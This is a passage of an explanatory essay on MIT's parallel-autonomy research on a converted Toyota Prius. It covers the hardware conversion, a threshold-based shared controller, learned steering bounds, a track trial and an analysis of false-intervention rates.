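The Prius suited the project because most of its controls are already electronic. In normal use, sensors turn the movement of a pedal into voltages, and one of the car's computers reads them and operates the brakes or the engine. Steering is only partly electronic. A shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, but an electric motor supplies most of the force that turns them, and the amount depends on how hard the driver twists the shaft.

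Naser and colleagues spliced extensions into the cables between the car's sensors and computers and connected them to their own circuit board. They attached nothing to the pedals, steering wheel or gear lever, so the car still looked and drove like an ordinary one. Other teams had fitted motors to move the controls, which can be slow, or had sent commands over the car's internal network, which requires confidential information from the manufacturer.

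Relays, which are electrically operated switches, give the car three modes:

- In manual mode, the driver's signals go straight to the car's computers, as in an unmodified Prius.
- In observational mode, the signals still reach the computers, but the board can read them on the way.
- In computer control, the board receives the driver's signals and sends voltages of its own to the computers. It can copy the driver's signals, ignore them, or replace them only when the shared controller requires it.

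In parallel autonomy, a computer replaces the driver's control signals with its own voltages only when needed to prevent a crash. These voltages have to be consistent with each other, because the car checks its sensors against one another. The steering sensor produces two voltages that mirror each other around 2.5 volts, so if one rises to 3.5 volts, the other must fall to 1.5. The two accelerator voltages always differ by 0.8 volts. For the brakes, the car compares the position of the pedal with the pressure of the brake fluid, and the team had to record pairs of position and pressure values to approximate how the two are related.

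If the voltages don't match, the car registers a fault and switches to a mode in which the driver can still steer and brake. The team added a watchdog circuit, with its own processor, that cuts power to the board if the board or the main computer stops sending a regular signal. The relays then switch back to manual mode. The driver also has two buttons, one that tells the software to give up control and one that physically cuts the board's power.

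When the Prius drives itself, touching the wheel or pedals also returns control to the driver. This can't work in parallel autonomy, because the driver is always using them. A driver who disagrees with a correction has to press a button or overpower the steering by hand. That is reasonable for a safety driver on a test track, but an ordinary driver might have only a second to react.

Falling back to manual can leave the wheel heavier to turn than in an unmodified Prius, because the car reduces or shuts off its power steering after a steering fault. Thomas Balch, an engineer on the project, told the control-hardware maker dSPACE (2019) that the lab's original board had steered poorly, and that with its replacement, unexpected dips in voltage were much less likely to trip an error in the car. dSPACE sold MIT the replacement, so the article is partly an advertisement, but Balch was criticizing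 his own lab's equipment. He also described a routine software update that slowed the computer's commands to one a second or fewer, which was too slow to control the car.

### The basic shared controller

The 2017 controller follows a path that the team chose in advance, on a map from an earlier drive. *MapLite* (Ort, Murthy and colleagues, 2020) reduced the need for such a map by taking the rough road layout from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. The car uses its own sensors to find the road surface and align the rough map with it.

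To set a safe speed, the basic controller surrounds the path ahead with a zone called the dynamic virtual bumper. Its dimensions grow with the square of the car's speed v:

width = w₀ + αv², length = h₀ + βv²

Here w₀ and h₀ are fixed margins, and α and β set how fast the zone grows. Squaring the speed makes sense because braking distance also grows with the square of speed. When the laser scanners detect an obstacle inside the zone, the software sets the maximum speed to the one at which the zone would end at the obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that h₀ is 2 metres and β is 0.5. At 4 metres a second the zone is 10 metres long. An obstacle 6.5 metres ahead reduces the maximum to 3 metres a second, and one 2 metres ahead reduces it to zero.

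The automated system takes over if the car exceeds the maximum speed or the driver's steering differs from the recommended angle by more than a threshold. It returns control to the driver once the car is back within the limits.

This is much cruder than the planner. It does nothing until the driver crosses a line and then replaces the driver's command, which Schwarting and colleagues criticized in older systems. It also treats the chosen path as the only correct one, so it would steer a driver back from a safe side road. Because the driver and computer take turns, it arguably fits the journal paper's definition of interleaved autonomy better than that of parallel autonomy.

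Naser and colleagues tested the system on closed tracks. The speed test they plotted lasted about ten seconds and stayed below 3.5 metres a second, about jogging pace. The system repeatedly took over when the driver went too fast, and in the team's video a relay clicks at each takeover. In a steering test of about 35 seconds, the system took over when the driver turned too far to either side.

The repeated takeovers are to be expected with a single threshold. The car slows to just below the limit, the driver gets control back with a foot still on the accelerator, and the speed rises past the limit again. The team planned to add hysteresis, meaning a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it.

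After the first takeover, the car took about half a second to slow to the limit. In that time a car travels 1.5 metres at 3 metres a second, which hardly matters, but more than 5 metres at 25 miles an hour. A controller that waits for the driver to cross a limit therefore needs a limit set well short of the danger, whereas a planner can start braking earlier.

The team also staged an encounter with a pedestrian. Low (2017), in *Before Self-Driving Cars, Developers Will Offer 'Parallel Autonomy'*, reproduces a WIRED report by Tom Simonite in which a man with a phone steps in front of the Prius while the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. The car stopped and stayed stopped until he was out of the way. Of the published car tests, this one is the closest to the scene at the junction. Daniela Rus told Simonite that a takeover sometimes "feels a little bit sudden", which is not surprising with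 a controller that switches.

Naser and colleagues describe the testing as extensive, but they don't report how many runs, failures or false interventions there were. They left user studies and a statistical analysis for later. The tests are good evidence that the converted car could read a driver's commands and override them, but they show almost nothing about how often it would do so correctly.

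### What became of the planner

Naser and colleagues also left integrating the ICRA planner, which they called "a more advanced shared controller", to future work. There is no sign that they published a test of it on the car. The journal version by Schwarting and colleagues, from later in 2017, contains only simulated results. No title among the publications that Rus and Karaman list for the Toyota project up to 2020 suggests such a test, nor does any title listed for the companion project they describe in *Decision Making for Parallel Autonomy in Clutter*. Schwarting's doctoral thesis (2021), *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, presents parallel autonomy as a "Guardian system", and its abstract mentions no trial on a car.

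The team may have run the planner on the Prius without publishing the result. The general approach can work on a real car. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* reports tests with human drivers in which a shared controller based on model predictive control reduced the risk of leaving the lane. But keeping to a lane is much easier than turning across traffic, so those tests don't show whether the planner can handle such turns on a real car.

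### Learning steering limits from camera images

The next published test on the Prius used a different method. In *Learning Steering Bounds for Parallel Autonomous Systems*, Amini, Paull and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate from a single camera image which steering angles a driver might reasonably choose.

Earlier networks of this kind produced one steering angle per image. That is little use for supervising a driver at a T-junction, where turning left or right is fine but going straight on is not. A single angle also includes no measure of confidence. Amini and colleagues instead divide the possible angles into 15 ranges, and the network assigns a probability to each. The ranges are 2.5 degrees wide near the centre, where drivers make fine adjustments, and up to 40 degrees wide at the extremes.

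The training data came from about seven hours of driving in cities, in suburbs and on highways, mostly around Boston. The correct answer for each image was the driver's steering angle at that moment, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The team showed the network roughly equal numbers of images from each range of steering angles to stop it from favouring any one direction. This probably makes the network's probabilities for sharp turns too high.

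The next step separates the possible manoeuvres. The software fits a mixture of bell curves to the 15 probabilities, starting with more curves than it needs and shrinking the ones that fit poorly. In one example it started with ten and ended with three, after about 200 steps. Each remaining curve stands for one manoeuvre, such as a left turn, and has a mean angle μ and a spread σ. The steering bounds for that manoeuvre are

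μ − ωσ to μ + ωσ

where ω is a number that the designers choose. A larger ω gives the driver more freedom. At one junction in the paper, the software found three separate ranges: a left turn, straight on with a slight bend to the right, and a right turn.

If the driver's angle falls within any of these ranges, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise the command becomes

½ × (driver's angle + nearest accepted angle)

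If the bounds run from −5 to 5 degrees and the driver asks for 25, the nearest accepted angle is 5. The command is halfway between the two, at 15 degrees, which is still 10 degrees outside the bounds. Amini and colleagues write that the vehicle "must respect" the bounds, but this rule only halves the excess, so a driver can get any angle by steering further.

Averaging has an advantage over the 2017 controller because a driver who strays slightly over the limit gets only a slight correction, with no sudden switch. On the Prius, the correction pulls on the steering wheel, and the software infers the angle the driver wants from the force the driver applies.

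A more basic problem is that the network learns what drivers usually do, which isn't always safe. If the drivers in the training data regularly cut a corner, the bounds will permit it. The method would also be little help with a left turn across traffic, because it controls only steering and a single image doesn't show how fast an oncoming car is travelling.

Amini and colleagues first tested the bounds on recorded driving kept out of the training data. With narrow bounds, a quarter of σ on either side of each mean, the average error was about 2 degrees. In their graph, this error is how far the human driver's angle fell outside the bounds, but their text uses a distance normally measured in standard deviations, not degrees, so the exact meaning is a little unclear. With bounds of 3σ, the error fell to about a quarter of a degree. Wider bounds always reduce this error, though, and bounds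 that accepted every angle would reduce it to zero. These results show that the network had learned to predict ordinary steering, but not whether it could catch a bad driver, which the team tested on the track.

### The track trial

The test track was about 2 kilometres long and had large cracks, heavy shadows, plants growing into the road and no lane markings. The team picked ten evenly spaced places along it and drove ten laps as a good driver and ten as an erratic driver, at about 25 miles an hour. The good driver steered as correctly as possible at each place, while the erratic driver tried to do something dangerous there, such as leaving the road.

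Each role therefore gave 100 passes. The system left the good driver alone in 97 of them and intervened against the erratic driver in 91. All three false interventions happened at two of the ten places. The system caught only six of the ten dangerous attempts at one place, but all ten at five others.

Amini and colleagues say the biggest failures came on tight turns. Tight turns leave less room for error, but the software used the same ω everywhere, so it could not tighten the bounds there. They do not give the value of ω. A smaller value would probably have caught more of the dangerous steering but also caused more false interventions.

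This is better evidence than the 2017 demonstrations, because the team counted successes and failures on a real car. Still, a driver who deliberately heads for the grass is easier to detect than one who drifts towards it while reading a message. The counts also record whether the system intervened, and under the averaging rule an intervention does not guarantee that the car stays on the road.

### Counting false interventions

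Amini and colleagues average the results for the two roles and report that the system behaved ideally 94% of the time. That average assumes half of all driving is dangerous. Real drivers make dangerous mistakes far less often, which changes the balance between correct and false interventions.

If a driver did something dangerous once in 1,000 passes, the system would have a 91% chance of catching it. It would also intervene in 3% of the 999 safe passes, or about 30 of them. That is about 33 false interventions for each dangerous act caught. The table shows how this ratio depends on the driver, using the rates from the trial.

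| Dangerous acts per 1,000 passes | False interventions | Dangerous acts caught | False interventions per act caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in the trial) | 15 | 455 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.91 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.09 | 330 |

The better the driver, the larger the share of corrections that are mistakes. The ratio of false interventions to dangerous acts caught is also uncertain because it rests on only three false interventions. If the passes were independent, the true rate of false interventions could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. The driver with one dangerous act per 1,000 passes would then experience from about 7 to more than 90 false interventions for each act caught.

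The good driver's ten laps took about half an hour, so the system made a false intervention about every ten minutes, counting only those at the ten places. Many people would switch off a system that tugged at the wheel that often for no reason.

To reduce false interventions to one per dangerous act caught, the system would have to not intervene in about 99.9% of this driver's safe passes. Showing that it does would take more than 3,000 safe passes without a false intervention, which is a lot of driving for a research group with a test track but not for a car company.

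### Is doing nothing harmless?

Amini and colleagues repeat the argument by Naser and colleagues that a system which does nothing when unsure can "do no harm", meaning that it should be no worse than the driver alone.

The nine misses in the track trial fit this argument, because when the system did not react to the driver's dangerous steering, the car did what it would have done without the system. The three false interventions do not fit it, because the system interfered while the driver was steering correctly. Amini and colleagues report no damage from these corrections, but the driver alone would have done better in those three passes.

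The 2018 system gives the driver more freedom when the network spreads its probabilities widely, because the bounds widen too. But a wide spread mainly means that drivers in the training data did different things in similar places, and it isn't a reliable sign that the scene is unfamiliar. A network can still put nearly all its probability on one wrong angle when the scene is unlike its seven hours of training. The bounds are then narrow, and the system corrects a good driver. Amini and colleagues concede that seven hours is unlikely to prepare the network for every complex situation. The project's publication list includes another 2018 paper, also with Amini as first author, on steering networks with "novelty detection", a way of recognizing unfamiliar images.

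The 2017 controller, as Naser and colleagues describe it, takes over whenever the car crosses a threshold. It does not measure confidence, so it cannot leave control with the driver when confidence is low.

If a system's confidence drops only after it has started to brake or steer, handing back control leaves the driver with a car at a speed or angle they did not choose.

The argument also assumes that people drive the same way with the system as without it. In the article that Low reproduces, Wendy Ju, who studied automation at Stanford University, told Simonite that researchers need to find out whether some people become more reckless when a robot is watching over them. Rus replied that her project would study this, and that feeling in control should keep drivers responsible. If a driver takes a risk only because they expect the car to step in, and it does nothing, they are worse off than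 if the car had never had the system.

A more modest claim, that such a system prevents more harm than it causes, is easier to defend. For the driver who does something dangerous once per 1,000 passes, this is true if the average false intervention does less than about one thirty-third of the harm that a real one prevents. That seems likely on an empty track, where a slight tug on the wheel does almost no harm and leaving the road could be fatal. It is less certain with a cyclist alongside, and Amini and colleagues do not report how strongly the system pulled on the wheel in its three mistakes.
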